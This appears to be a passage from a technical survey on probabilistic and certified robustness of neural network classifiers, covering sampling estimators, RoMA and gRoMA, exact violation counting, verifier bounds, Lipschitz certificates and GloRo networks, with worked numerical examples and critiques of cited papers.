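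Image corruptions can be much harsher. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a ResNet-18 that was 90.68% accurate on clean images of colorectal tissue. The share of neighbours that kept the label was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. A single "robustness to natural noise" figure for this model would depend mostly on the choice of corruptions.

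Sometimes users add the noise themselves to protect their privacy, so its distribution is known exactly. Zheng and Hu (2025), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, use this distribution and a robust radius to get a lower bound on the share. The label stays the same at least as often as the noise stays within that radius. In their example, a classifier assigns class 1 to numbers between 0.2 and 0.8. The input is 0.5, and the user adds Laplace noise of scale 1/a, where a smaller a means more privacy. The noise stays within the robust radius of 0.3 with probability 1 − e^(−0.3a), which is 0.45 at a = 2. Keeping the label 80% of the time requires a to be about 5.4.

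The same argument works with a certificate, but the bound weakens quickly as the number of input entries grows. In the running example, with two entries and σ = 0.25, the noisy input stays within 0.5 of x with probability 0.865, which is a reasonable lower bound on the true share of 0.977. With 3,072 entries, that probability is practically zero.

### Estimating the share

The simplest estimator uses Monte Carlo sampling. It draws M noisy copies of the input, classifies them and computes the share that keep the label. The standard error, √(S(1 − S)/M), shrinks as 1/√M. For the running example, it is 0.015 with 100 samples and 0.0015 with 10,000.

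The standard error of the estimated share doesn't depend on the input's dimension. Scher and Trügler expect this method to fail when inputs have many dimensions, because sampling cannot explore such a large space, but that is an obstacle to finding a small region of errors rather than to estimating the share. The number of samples needed depends on the precision required. PRBench uses 100 samples per input, and one of its measures counts the inputs with a share of at least 0.99. An input whose true share is 0.98 will pass that test about 40% of the time.

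Han and colleagues found that sampling took around 10,000 copies per input to settle, and looked for something faster. They began with linear classifiers, for which an exact formula exists. For each rival class i, let m_i be the logit margin over that class at x and w_i the gradient of that margin. The ratio

z_i = m_i / (σ‖w_i‖)

is the distance to the boundary with class i, measured in units of σ. With two classes the share is Φ(z), which gives the running example's Φ(2). Certificates based on random noise use this relation in reverse, to get from a share to a radius.

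With more classes, a neighbour keeps the label only if no other class scores higher. Adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count some perturbations more than once, because a single perturbation can cross several boundaries. The exact share is the probability that K − 1 standard normal variables all stay below their respective z_i, where the correlation between two of them is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. At right angles the correlation is zero and the probabilities multiply, as in the example with two boundaries. Otherwise there is no closed form and the computer has to approximate the probability by sampling, but only in K − 1 dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is nine dimensions, instead of the input's 3,072.

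Applying the formula to a deep network requires a linear approximation of the network. The Taylor estimator builds this approximation from the margins and gradients at x. Noise changes the linear part of a margin in proportion to σ and the neglected curvature term in proportion to σ², so the estimator's error relative to the linear part grows with σ times the curvature, divided by the length of the gradient.

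Han and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for quadratic boundaries. With more than two classes, their bound multiplies the ratios for all the rival classes together. If one boundary is flat, the product is zero, even though another boundary's curvature causes an error. The bound therefore seems to hold only for two classes, and a version for more classes would have to add the errors.

The second estimator, MMSE (for "minimum mean squared error"), averages the margins and gradients over a few noisy copies before applying the formula. This gives the linear function that best fits the network across the neighbourhood, whereas the Taylor estimator uses the one that fits best at the centre. Suppose the margin in the running example also curved downwards equally in all directions, enough for the noise to lower it by 1 on average. The Taylor estimator would still return 0.977. The MMSE estimator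 would use the average margin of 1 and return Φ(1) = 0.84, which is nearly exact when the input has many entries.

In their experiments on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the MMSE estimates were closest to those from 10,000 samples, and the Taylor estimates were nearly as close. Both became less accurate as σ grew, but they stayed accurate over a wider range of σ on networks trained to have small gradients, which are closer to linear. The table gives run times for 50 images on one GPU, first with noisy copies processed one at a time and then in batches.

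| Estimator | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 10,000 samples | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| Monte Carlo, 1,000 samples | 2 min | 4 s |
| MMSE, 5 samples | 6 s | 2 s |
| Taylor | 2 s | under 1 s |

Han and colleagues report that Taylor is 35 times faster than sampling and MMSE is 17 times faster. These figures correspond to the batched times, which are the fair comparison because the copies don't have to be processed one by one. But 1,000 samples already bring the standard error below 0.016, and at that precision MMSE is only about twice as fast as sampling. The linear estimators are most useful when someone wants precise shares for a whole dataset and the network is smooth enough for the estimates to be reliable.

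Another shortcut replaces the multivariate normal probability with 1/(1 + Σ exp(−z_i)), which has the same form as the softmax. Han and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on the ResNet-18 at σ = 0.05. In the running example it would give 0.881 instead of 0.977, so the shortcut is worth checking before use.

### Fragile images and fragile classes

A fast estimator makes it possible to rank every image in a dataset by the share of its neighbours that keep the label. Han and colleagues took the 25 images with the highest shares and the 25 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class. The low-share images tended to have muted colours and objects that blended into the background, while the high-share images were bright with strong contrast. A small network learned to tell the two groups apart with 92% accuracy. When Han and colleagues instead grouped the images by the softmax score at the image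 itself, accuracy was only 58%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 74% and 55%.

They read this as evidence that the share identifies vulnerable images better than the softmax score does. The CIFAR-10 test set had only 50 images, but the gap is too large to be chance alone. The experiment most directly shows that images with a low share look different from images with a high one.

The share also varied between classes. The CIFAR-10 network was more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes, and a network for clothing images was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers. The share did not track accuracy, although Han and colleagues had expected it to. A per-class accuracy table may therefore not show which classes are most vulnerable to noise.

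### Penalising spread

Two inputs can have the same mean confidence for different reasons. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) encountered this in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant, for instance, what change would have led to acceptance. It is useless if the lender retrains the model and the new version also rejects the changed application. When the researchers retrained a credit model with one data point left out, only 72.8% to 92.5% of the explanations from four existing methods still worked.

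Their models were ensembles of decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another, so a point with a high score can have neighbours with low ones. They proposed to score a point by the mean of the model's output over Gaussian neighbours minus the standard deviation:

R(x) = mean of p_c(x + δ) − standard deviation of p_c(x + δ)

In the running example the standard deviation is 0.12, so R is 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. For another two-class input, 84% of the neighbours score 0.98 and the other 16% score 0.10. The mean is also 0.84, but the standard deviation is 0.32, so R is only 0.52. The mean alone does not show that the model gives 16% of the neighbours the wrong label with a confidence of 0.90.

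The standard deviation also tightens the bound that the mean gives on the share of neighbours scoring 0.5 or less. If the mean μ is above 0.5 and the standard deviation is s, Cantelli's inequality limits that share to at most s²/(s² + (μ − 0.5)²). In the running example, this bound is 12%, while the bound from the mean alone is 32% and the true share is 2.3%.

Dutta and colleagues moved each explanation away from the boundary until R passed a threshold, after which nearly all of them survived retraining. This is good evidence that the score predicts whether an explanation will survive changes in the model, its intended purpose, but weaker evidence about noise in the input. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) later introduced a different measure of robustness to model changes for neural networks, which depends on the network's Lipschitz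 constant near the point. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that computing robustness to plausible model changes exactly is NP-complete, so they estimate it with probabilistic guarantees.

R is insensitive to rare errors. If 999 neighbours in 1,000 score 0.95 and the last one scores 0.10, the standard deviation is only 0.027 and R is 0.92, even though the model confidently misclassifies that last neighbour. The error has just as little effect on the share of neighbours that keep the label. Assessing such errors from a modest number of samples requires an assumption about the tail of the scores, for example by fitting a distribution to them.

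## Estimating the chance of a confident error

Counting errors in a random sample works poorly when the errors are rare. If a classifier gives one neighbour in 10,000 a wrong label with high confidence, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no such neighbour. Levy and Katz designed RoMA to estimate how often such errors occur from small samples. It fits a normal curve to the confidence scores and uses the area above a threshold to estimate the chance of a confident error.

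The idea comes from the certification of jet engines. Engines occasionally fail, so manufacturers calculate the mean time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole system. Levy and Katz want engineers to be able to do the same with a neural network. Their method covers random disturbances, such as a scratched camera lens or disrupted communication, and deliberately excludes attacks.

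RoMA estimates probabilistic local robustness (PLR), which turns the worst-case condition of distinct robustness into a probability over random neighbours x′ in the ε-ball:

PLR(x) = P[label(x′) = label(x), or the highest score at x′ is below η]

The chance of a confident error is 1 − PLR.

### From a sample to a probability

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random neighbours of x, usually 1,000 and usually uniformly from the ε-ball.
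2. Run the classifier on each one and record the highest score of any class other than the label of x.
3. Check whether these wrong-class scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.
4. If they don't, apply a Box–Cox transformation and test again. If the second test also fails, stop without a result.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and find z, the number of standard deviations from the mean up to the threshold. The PLR is then Φ(z).

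In Levy and Katz's example, 10,000 neighbours of a CIFAR-10 image have wrong-class scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. With η = 0.6, z is (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71, which gives a PLR of 95.7% and a 4.3% chance of a confident error. (The paper prints z = 1.741 and 95.91%, slightly more than its rounded inputs give.)

The result depends heavily on the threshold. A mean of 0.499 implies that a wrong class scores above 0.5, and is therefore predicted, in almost half of the neighbours. At η = 0.5, the same image would have a PLR of about 51%.

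Levy and Katz write that a neighbour is a confident error "if and only if" its wrong-class score exceeds the threshold η. That is true only if η is at least 0.5, because a class can exceed a lower threshold without having the highest score. With a lower threshold, RoMA can count a neighbour as an error even though its label is unchanged. This underestimates the classifier's robustness, which is safer than overestimating it. The experiments use η = 0.6, so this doesn't affect them.

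The Box–Cox transformation replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln s if λ = 0. Software picks the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal distribution. The transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so RoMA can apply it to the threshold too and compare the scores with the threshold as before. For a second image, λ was 0.534, and the transformed scores had a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold of 0.6 becomes −0.447, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a confident error is about 1 in 10,000.

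If the transformed scores are normal and λ is known, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 has a relative standard error of about 35% with 1,000 samples. Plain counting would need around 82,000 samples to achieve the same error.

### Results on images

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a VGG16 network. Only 1,282 images had normally distributed scores before any transformation. When RoMA could transform the scores, it returned a result for 90.48% of the images at ε = 0.04. In an experiment that varied the radius, it returned a result for 82% of the queries. The average PLR fell as the radius grew, and it rose with longer training.

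The average chance of a confident error was 0.61% for trucks and 0.63% for cars, but 2.77% for both birds and dogs and 2.89% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could require different levels of robustness for different classes, such as a higher level for stop signs than for parking signs.

They also call the standard deviations within the cat and truck classes very small, and conclude that the two classes are far apart. But the standard deviations are 8.8 and 4.3 percentage points, and the averages differ by only 2.3 points, so many cat images must be more robust than many truck images. The difference in averages still looks real, because each average covers roughly 900 images and the gap is about seven standard errors.

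These averages exclude images without a result. For these images, Levy and Katz suggest drawing a larger sample or evaluating other inputs. A larger sample makes the test better at detecting departures from normality, so it helps only if the original failure was due to chance. Evaluating other inputs gives no information about the one that failed.

### From single inputs to a class

An engineer certifying a component needs to know how it behaves on more than one image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend RoMA to whole classes in *gRoMA*. Their tool draws images of a class, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. They tested a DenseNet with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images per class, which took less than 21 minutes per class. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. All the aeroplanes were Airbus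 A320-200s, which made that class unusually uniform.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The paper defines the class score as the probability that the confidence in the class changes by less than 0.07 between an image and a random neighbour, which is a sampled version of standard robustness. But gRoMA averages results from RoMA, which checks whether the confidence in any wrong class exceeds a threshold. If the confidence in the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the neighbour fails the paper's definition but passes RoMA's check at any threshold above 0.15.

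The error bound has a more serious problem. Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of n independent values from a range of width R misses the true mean by t or more with probability at most

2 · exp(−2nt²/R²).

They report that the probability of an error above 5 percentage points is below 0.16% for every class. But PLR values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the range R should be 1, and with 100 images the formula then gives 1.21, which is too high to bound a probability. They instead set R to ten standard deviations of the observed values, assuming the values are normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that covers every possible value, and a few very fragile images could easily fall outside theirs. With R = 1, the same guarantee would require about 1,400 images per class. Even then, a margin of 5 points would be too wide to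 separate classes whose scores differ by 0.4 points.

### A normal middle and an unknown tail

The Anderson–Darling test cannot ensure that RoMA never treats an abnormal distribution as normal, although Levy and Katz claim that it does and that RoMA's results are therefore sound. They accept the scores as normal when the test's significance value is above 0.15, which means only that the sample shows no strong evidence against normality. Samples also contain few points in the far tail, which is the part RoMA is meant to estimate.

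In the running example with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, the logit margins of the neighbours are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the chance of a confident error can be calculated exactly. The table compares this exact value with the estimate each fit would give from a very large sample, both in confident errors per million neighbours.

| Threshold η | Exact | Normal fit, no transformation | Normal fit after Box–Cox |
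|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8,100 | 180 | 13,000 |
| 0.8 | 350 | 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | under 0.001 | 1,400 |

Without a transformation, the normal curve misses almost all the errors, so the test in step 3 is worthwhile. The best Box–Cox transformation here, with λ of about 0.17, brings the fitted cumulative curve to within about one percentage point of the true one everywhere, and a sample of a few hundred would probably pass the test. Yet at η = 0.95 the estimate is more than 3,000 times too high. The fitted curve also implies that one neighbour in a thousand scores above 1, which is impossible.

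Those estimates are too pessimistic, which is the safer mistake, but RoMA can also be too optimistic if the classifier has a small pocket of errors. Suppose that 999 neighbours in 1,000 have normally distributed wrong-class scores with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05, and that in the remaining one a wrong class scores 0.9. A sample of 1,000 misses the pocket 37% of the time. When it does, the sampled scores are normally distributed, and RoMA estimates the chance of a score above 0.6 at less than 1 in 10¹⁵, when it is really 1 in 1,000. Counting the errors in the same sample would also find none, but it would support only the correct claim that the error rate is probably below 0.5%.

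Mu and Lim (2025) make a similar point in *Get Global Guarantees*, where they say that approximate probabilistic methods in general may miss critical adversarial inputs and so overestimate robustness. They prefer exact hypothesis tests on the sampled outcomes.

### Comparison with exact counting

For small networks, a verifier can compute the error rate without any assumption about the scores. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use a verifier to check whether a region contains an unsafe input, and then whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, they split the region in half and repeat. Eventually every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adding up the unsafe pieces gives the violation rate. They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, so running times can grow very quickly with problem size.

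Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2026) compared RoMA with this method in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*. The table gives the results for the six networks on which exact counting finished.

| Inputs to the network | Violation rate, exact (%) | Violation rate, RoMA (%) | Time, exact (s) | Time, RoMA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.88 | 20.76 | 794 | 487 |
| 2 | 55.44 | 54.44 | 374 | 458 |
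| 2 | 68.20 | 67.94 | 211 | 466 |
| 5 | 10.60 | 9.64 | 2,636 | 467 |
| 5 | 50.33 | 50.48 | 3,696 | 486 |
| 5 | 95.35 | 95.41 | 3,561 | 444 |

No estimate was off by more than one percentage point. Exact counting was faster on two of the smallest networks, but it timed out after 24 hours on a network with ten inputs and on all five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA took less than 16 minutes on each of them.

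Marzari and colleagues also developed CountingProVe, which provides an independent check for the cases that timed out. This randomised method gives an interval for the violation rate with at least 99% statistical confidence. It took about four hours for each of these ACAS Xu networks and produced intervals between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points wide. RoMA's estimates, from 0.82% to 2.79%, all fall inside these intervals.

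These results are good evidence that RoMA works for common errors, but they barely test whether the normal curve fits in the far tail. The lowest violation rate in the table is 10.6%, which is high enough to measure by counting errors among random inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error would be at most half a percentage point on any of these networks. RoMA underestimated the violation rate in four of the six cases. On the network with the 10.6% rate, its estimate was too low by about one eleventh.

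Verifiers have also improved since then. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divide the input space into boxes that are safe, unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the chance of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Both methods keep splitting the most probable undecided boxes, so they can stop with a guaranteed range before reaching an exact count. Li and colleagues place the splits near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound. Their benchmarks include ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. An image with thousands of entries is far harder to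 divide into boxes, so these methods weaken the case for RoMA mainly on small networks.

### Word substitutions and typing errors

Levy, Ashrov and Katz focus mainly on language models. They tested two versions of BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, on classifying the sentiment of 1,821 sentences. They created up to 1,000 variants of each sentence by replacing random words with similar ones, rather than adding noise to numbers. The scores were normally distributed for 81.60% of the sentences with one version and 75.07% with the other. The average PLR was 97.18% and 96.60%, respectively, at a threshold of 0.5, which with two classes means that the label stays the same. The whole test set took less than 36 minutes.

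When they simulated typing errors by replacing single characters, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. But there are few enough possible single-character errors to try them all, so they could check the estimates. From 500 sentences with 500 typing errors each, they estimated PLRs of 94.44% and 93.94%, while the exact values for the full test set were 94.61% and 93.84%.

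The agreement suggests that RoMA's averages can be accurate even when the data fail a normality test. It is weaker evidence about individual sentences, because overestimates for some can cancel underestimates for others. The two versions of BERT also differ by only 0.6 points in the experiment with words and 0.8 points in the one with typing errors.

### A target of one failure in a billion hours

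Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using RoMA and gRoMA to regulate AI. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require evidence of safety but don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Under their proposal, an authority sets a maximum failure probability and the perturbations that the system must tolerate. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if this bound does not exceed the maximum. Testers don't need the network's weights, so an outside body could repeat the test after each update.

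Separating these two decisions is useful even if RoMA is the wrong tool for the second, because a regulator who has to publish an acceptable failure rate cannot leave that judgement to the developer.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a car's emergency braking system and borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They divide this limit among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. But they report no measured failure rate for the system, and they leave certifying a real system to future work.

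They also cite RoMA's agreement with exact counting to within 1% as support for using RoMA in mission-critical systems. One percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Exact counting timed out on the ACAS Xu networks, although Levy and Perl name ACAS Xu as an example of a network small enough for it.

A normally distributed value has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ of being more than 6 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 samples is typically only about 3.2 above it. RoMA would therefore have to extrapolate well beyond its samples to estimate a probability that small.

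Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption if the tester counts actual errors, but it requires an enormous number of samples. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ at a statistical confidence level of 0.99, the tester would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, even if none of them fails. At a million samples per second, this would take around 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. An exact binomial bound would need only about 4.6 billion samples without a failure, which is at least conceivable in simulation.

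The units also differ, because RoMA estimates a probability per perturbed input and the aviation limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 inputs an hour. If every misclassified picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would be about 10⁻¹⁴. A real braking system would probably combine several pictures before acting, so converting between the two rates requires a model of the whole system.

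In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) count how many random neighbours of an input keep its label, and send the input to a human expert when too few do. This method does not rely on a normal curve. They choose the radius and the cutoff using genuine and adversarial inputs, and report that detection is good enough for aviation requirements in some classes. If those requirements mean an error rate of 10⁻⁹, an ordinary test set is too small to show that they are met. With 10,000 independent tests and no errors, one could conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

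Levy and Perl concede that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic region and falsely certify an unsafe system, and that RoMA cannot issue a valid certificate when the scores aren't normal. In that case they suggest either testing exhaustively or narrowing the set of perturbations until the scores become normal, with a clear statement of what remains uncertified. But narrowing the perturbations to suit the estimator changes a requirement that the authority was supposed to fix in advance. In their example, they replace typing errors with word substitutions, but the language model's users would still make typing errors.

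## Proving confidence bounds with verifiers and Lipschitz constants

Testing a sample of neighbours can miss a narrow region of errors, however large the sample. A verifier instead computes bounds that hold at every input in the ball. For each rival class, it computes a lower bound on the logit gap, which is the predicted class's logit minus the rival's. If all these lower bounds are positive, the label cannot change within the ball. They also give a lower bound on the confidence score.

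### Three ways to bound a small network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), logit margin m = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Here h₁ and h₂ are also the logits of the two classes. At the input (1, 0.5) they are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1 and the confidence score is 0.731. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8.

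Interval propagation passes these ranges through the network one operation at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 1.1. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, a negative bound that does not certify robustness.

The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are both exact, so all the error comes from the final subtraction. h₁ falls to 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.7, while h₂ rises to 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.3. The subtraction combines these two extremes because the intervals don't record that they require different inputs.

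Linear relaxation keeps this information by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ is positive throughout the ball, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, which makes the second neuron "unstable". Between −0.1 and 1.1, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so

h₂ ≤ (1.1/1.2) · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1).

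Subtracting this from h₁ gives m ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092. The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is 0.35. This is enough to certify the label.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the ball according to the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Where x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The true minimum is therefore 0.4, which the margin reaches, for example, at (1, 0.2).

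| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 0.3 | Lower bound on confidence | Certifies the label at radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | 0.587 | 0.417 |
| Branch and bound | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.5 |

The differences matter more for a confidence threshold than for the label. A threshold of η = 0.59 requires a margin above 0.364. Linear relaxation certifies the label but cannot prove this margin, while branch and bound can. A threshold of 0.6 requires a margin above 0.405, which does not hold at the point (1, 0.2).

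Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because they have finitely many neurons to split. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear on each piece of the ball, and linear programming finds the exact minimum there. With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ pieces, which is over a billion for n = 30. A verifier avoids most of them by discarding a piece as soon as its lower bound is high enough. The worst case is still hard because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues explain.

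The winning tool in recent competitions, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reproduce its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. When the verifier needs a line below the graph of an unstable ReLU, it can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The α part of the tool adjusts such choices by gradient ascent to get the best final bound. The β part incorporates the sign constraints from each split into the bounds.

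A tighter relaxation would reduce the amount of splitting needed. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, describes the existing linear and semidefinite relaxations as overly conservative and solves a stricter one that keeps certain non-negativity constraints. Its bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer.

### From logit gaps to confidence

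Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the winning logit gives a formula that depends only on the gaps:

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_c − z_j))), where the sum runs over every class j other than c.

As in the earlier calculation for rescaled logits, if every gap is at least g throughout the ball, the confidence score is at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−g)).

To guarantee a threshold η, the verifier must therefore prove that g is at least ln((K − 1) · η / (1 − η)), whereas a label certificate only requires g to be above 0. For η = 0.9, the bound is 2.20 with two classes, 4.39 (ln 81) with ten, and 9.10 with a thousand.

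The conversion is exact for two classes but can be loose for more, partly because it treats every rival class as if it were as close as the closest one. For example, if one rival in a ten-class problem has a gap of at least 2 and the other eight have gaps of at least 6, using g = 2 for all nine guarantees a confidence of only 0.451. Putting each rival's own bound into the sum guarantees 0.866 with almost no extra computation.

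Even bounding each gap separately can be too pessimistic, because the gaps may reach their minimums at different points in the ball. In a three-class example, let the gaps be 2 − t and 2 + t, where t varies between −1 and 1 across the ball. Each gap has a minimum of 1, so the separate bounds give a lower bound of 0.576 on confidence. But when one gap is 1, the other is 3, so the true minimum confidence is 0.705. If the bounds on the gaps are loose, the confidence bound is lower still.

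A complete verifier for logit gaps is therefore not automatically complete for confidence. With ten classes and η = 0.9, confidence certainly stays above 0.9 throughout the ball if the smallest gap there is above 4.39. If the smallest gap is below 2.20, confidence certainly falls below 0.9 somewhere in the ball, because a single rival class that close is enough to lower it that far. Between the two values, the result also depends on the gaps to the other classes, so the verifier has to handle the softmax itself. PyRAT's developers say that their verifier has built-in bounds for the softmax, but they claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

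Upper bounds on the gaps give an upper bound on the confidence score, so a verifier can also prove standard robustness. In the small network, the margin ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 over the ball, and the confidence score ranges from 0.599 to 0.832. The score at the centre is 0.731, so the largest change is 0.132. Standard robustness holds with γ = 0.14 but not with γ = 0.13.

Such properties have become easier to state. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the competition's format for writing properties could not express linear arithmetic constraints, such as "this gap stays above 4.39". To verify one, users could add a layer to the network that performs the arithmetic. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports these constraints and nonlinear operations. Every benchmark in the regular track is now available in the new format.

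### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate replaces the layer-by-layer analysis of each ball with a single number L, an upper bound on how fast any logit gap can change, as in Murray's check. If m is the smallest gap at x, every gap at distance d is at least m − L · d. The label is therefore stable at all distances below m/L, and the confidence score in a ball of radius ε is at least

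1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−(m − Lε))).

Let g be the gap needed to reach a confidence threshold η. Confidence meets this threshold up to a radius of (m − g)/L, so requiring confidence as well as a stable label shortens the certified radius by g/L. In the running example with η = 0.8, the certified radius is 0.153, which matches the direct calculation.

Bounding the logits first and then converting to confidence is better than bounding the confidence score directly. With two classes, the confidence score changes at most a quarter as fast as the logit margin, so in the running example it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. At ε = 0.25, the direct bound therefore guarantees a confidence of at least 0.881 − 0.25 = 0.631. Converting the lowest margin in the ball, which is 1, gives the exact minimum confidence of 0.731.

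Brau and colleagues state the certificate in terms of the whole vector of logits. If a step of length d moves this vector by at most L′ · d in ℓ2 distance, the gap between two logits changes by at most √2 · L′ · d. The gap changes most when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, uses the same quantities to derive a radius for other norms.

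The hard part is finding a small enough L. The usual method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a linear layer, this constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. In the small network above, the first layer and the final subtraction each have a constant of √2, so the product is 2. This is the network's exact Lipschitz constant, and the certified ℓ2 radius of 1/2 is the true distance from the input to the decision boundary.

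In larger networks, the product of the layers' constants usually overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant by a lot. If one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 100. But the two layers cancel out for positive inputs, and the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and the overestimates multiply with depth.

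Brau and colleagues describe three ways to design networks without this problem, all of which try to keep the weight matrices orthogonal or close to it. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and it stretches no direction more than any other. The first way is to penalise departures from orthogonality during training, but this only gets the matrices close. The second is to compute each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. The third is to use an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

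Such a network certifies an input in one forward pass, which a branch-and-bound verifier cannot do. The approach does not yet extend well to transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### An output that means "not robust here"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier. Their GloRo networks have one extra output, written ⊥, which wins whenever the network cannot certify the input. If c is the predicted class and L_i bounds how fast the logit of class i can change, the extra logit is

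z_⊥ = the largest value of z_i + (L_i + L_c) · ε over all classes i other than c.

This formula assumes that every other class's logit rises as fast as possible while the predicted class's logit falls as fast as possible. If the predicted class scores higher than ⊥ under this assumption, no other class can score higher than it within the ball. In the small network, both logits have a Lipschitz constant of √2. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, the ⊥ logit is 0.5 + 2.83 × 0.3 = 1.35, which is below 1.5, so the network returns the label. At 0.4, the ⊥ logit is 1.63 and the network returns ⊥, although the label is stable up to 0.5. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the gap between the logits directly. The gap's constant is 2, so the ⊥ logit at radius 0.4 is 1.3 and the network returns the label.

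The extra output also gives a bound on confidence, because the winning logit minus z_⊥ is a lower bound on every gap in the ball and can serve as g in the conversion formula. At radius 0.3 in the small network, the simple version gives g = 0.15 and a confidence of at least 0.538. The tighter version gives g = 0.4 and a bound of 0.599, which is the exact minimum. With ten classes, adding 4.39 to z_⊥ would make the network return ⊥ unless it could guarantee a confidence of at least 0.9 throughout the ball.

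Abstaining also avoids the objection by Ren and colleagues that a classifier with the same label-robust radius everywhere must give every input the same label. Any path from one class to another must cross a region where a GloRo network returns ⊥. If two inputs are within 2ε of each other and both receive ordinary labels, their midpoint is within ε of both, so the labels must match.

Training needs little change. Leino and colleagues add ⊥ as a class but never mark it as correct, so an ordinary loss penalises the network for every training input that it cannot certify. This discourages steepness anywhere in the network. A network they trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, correctly classified and certified 63% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

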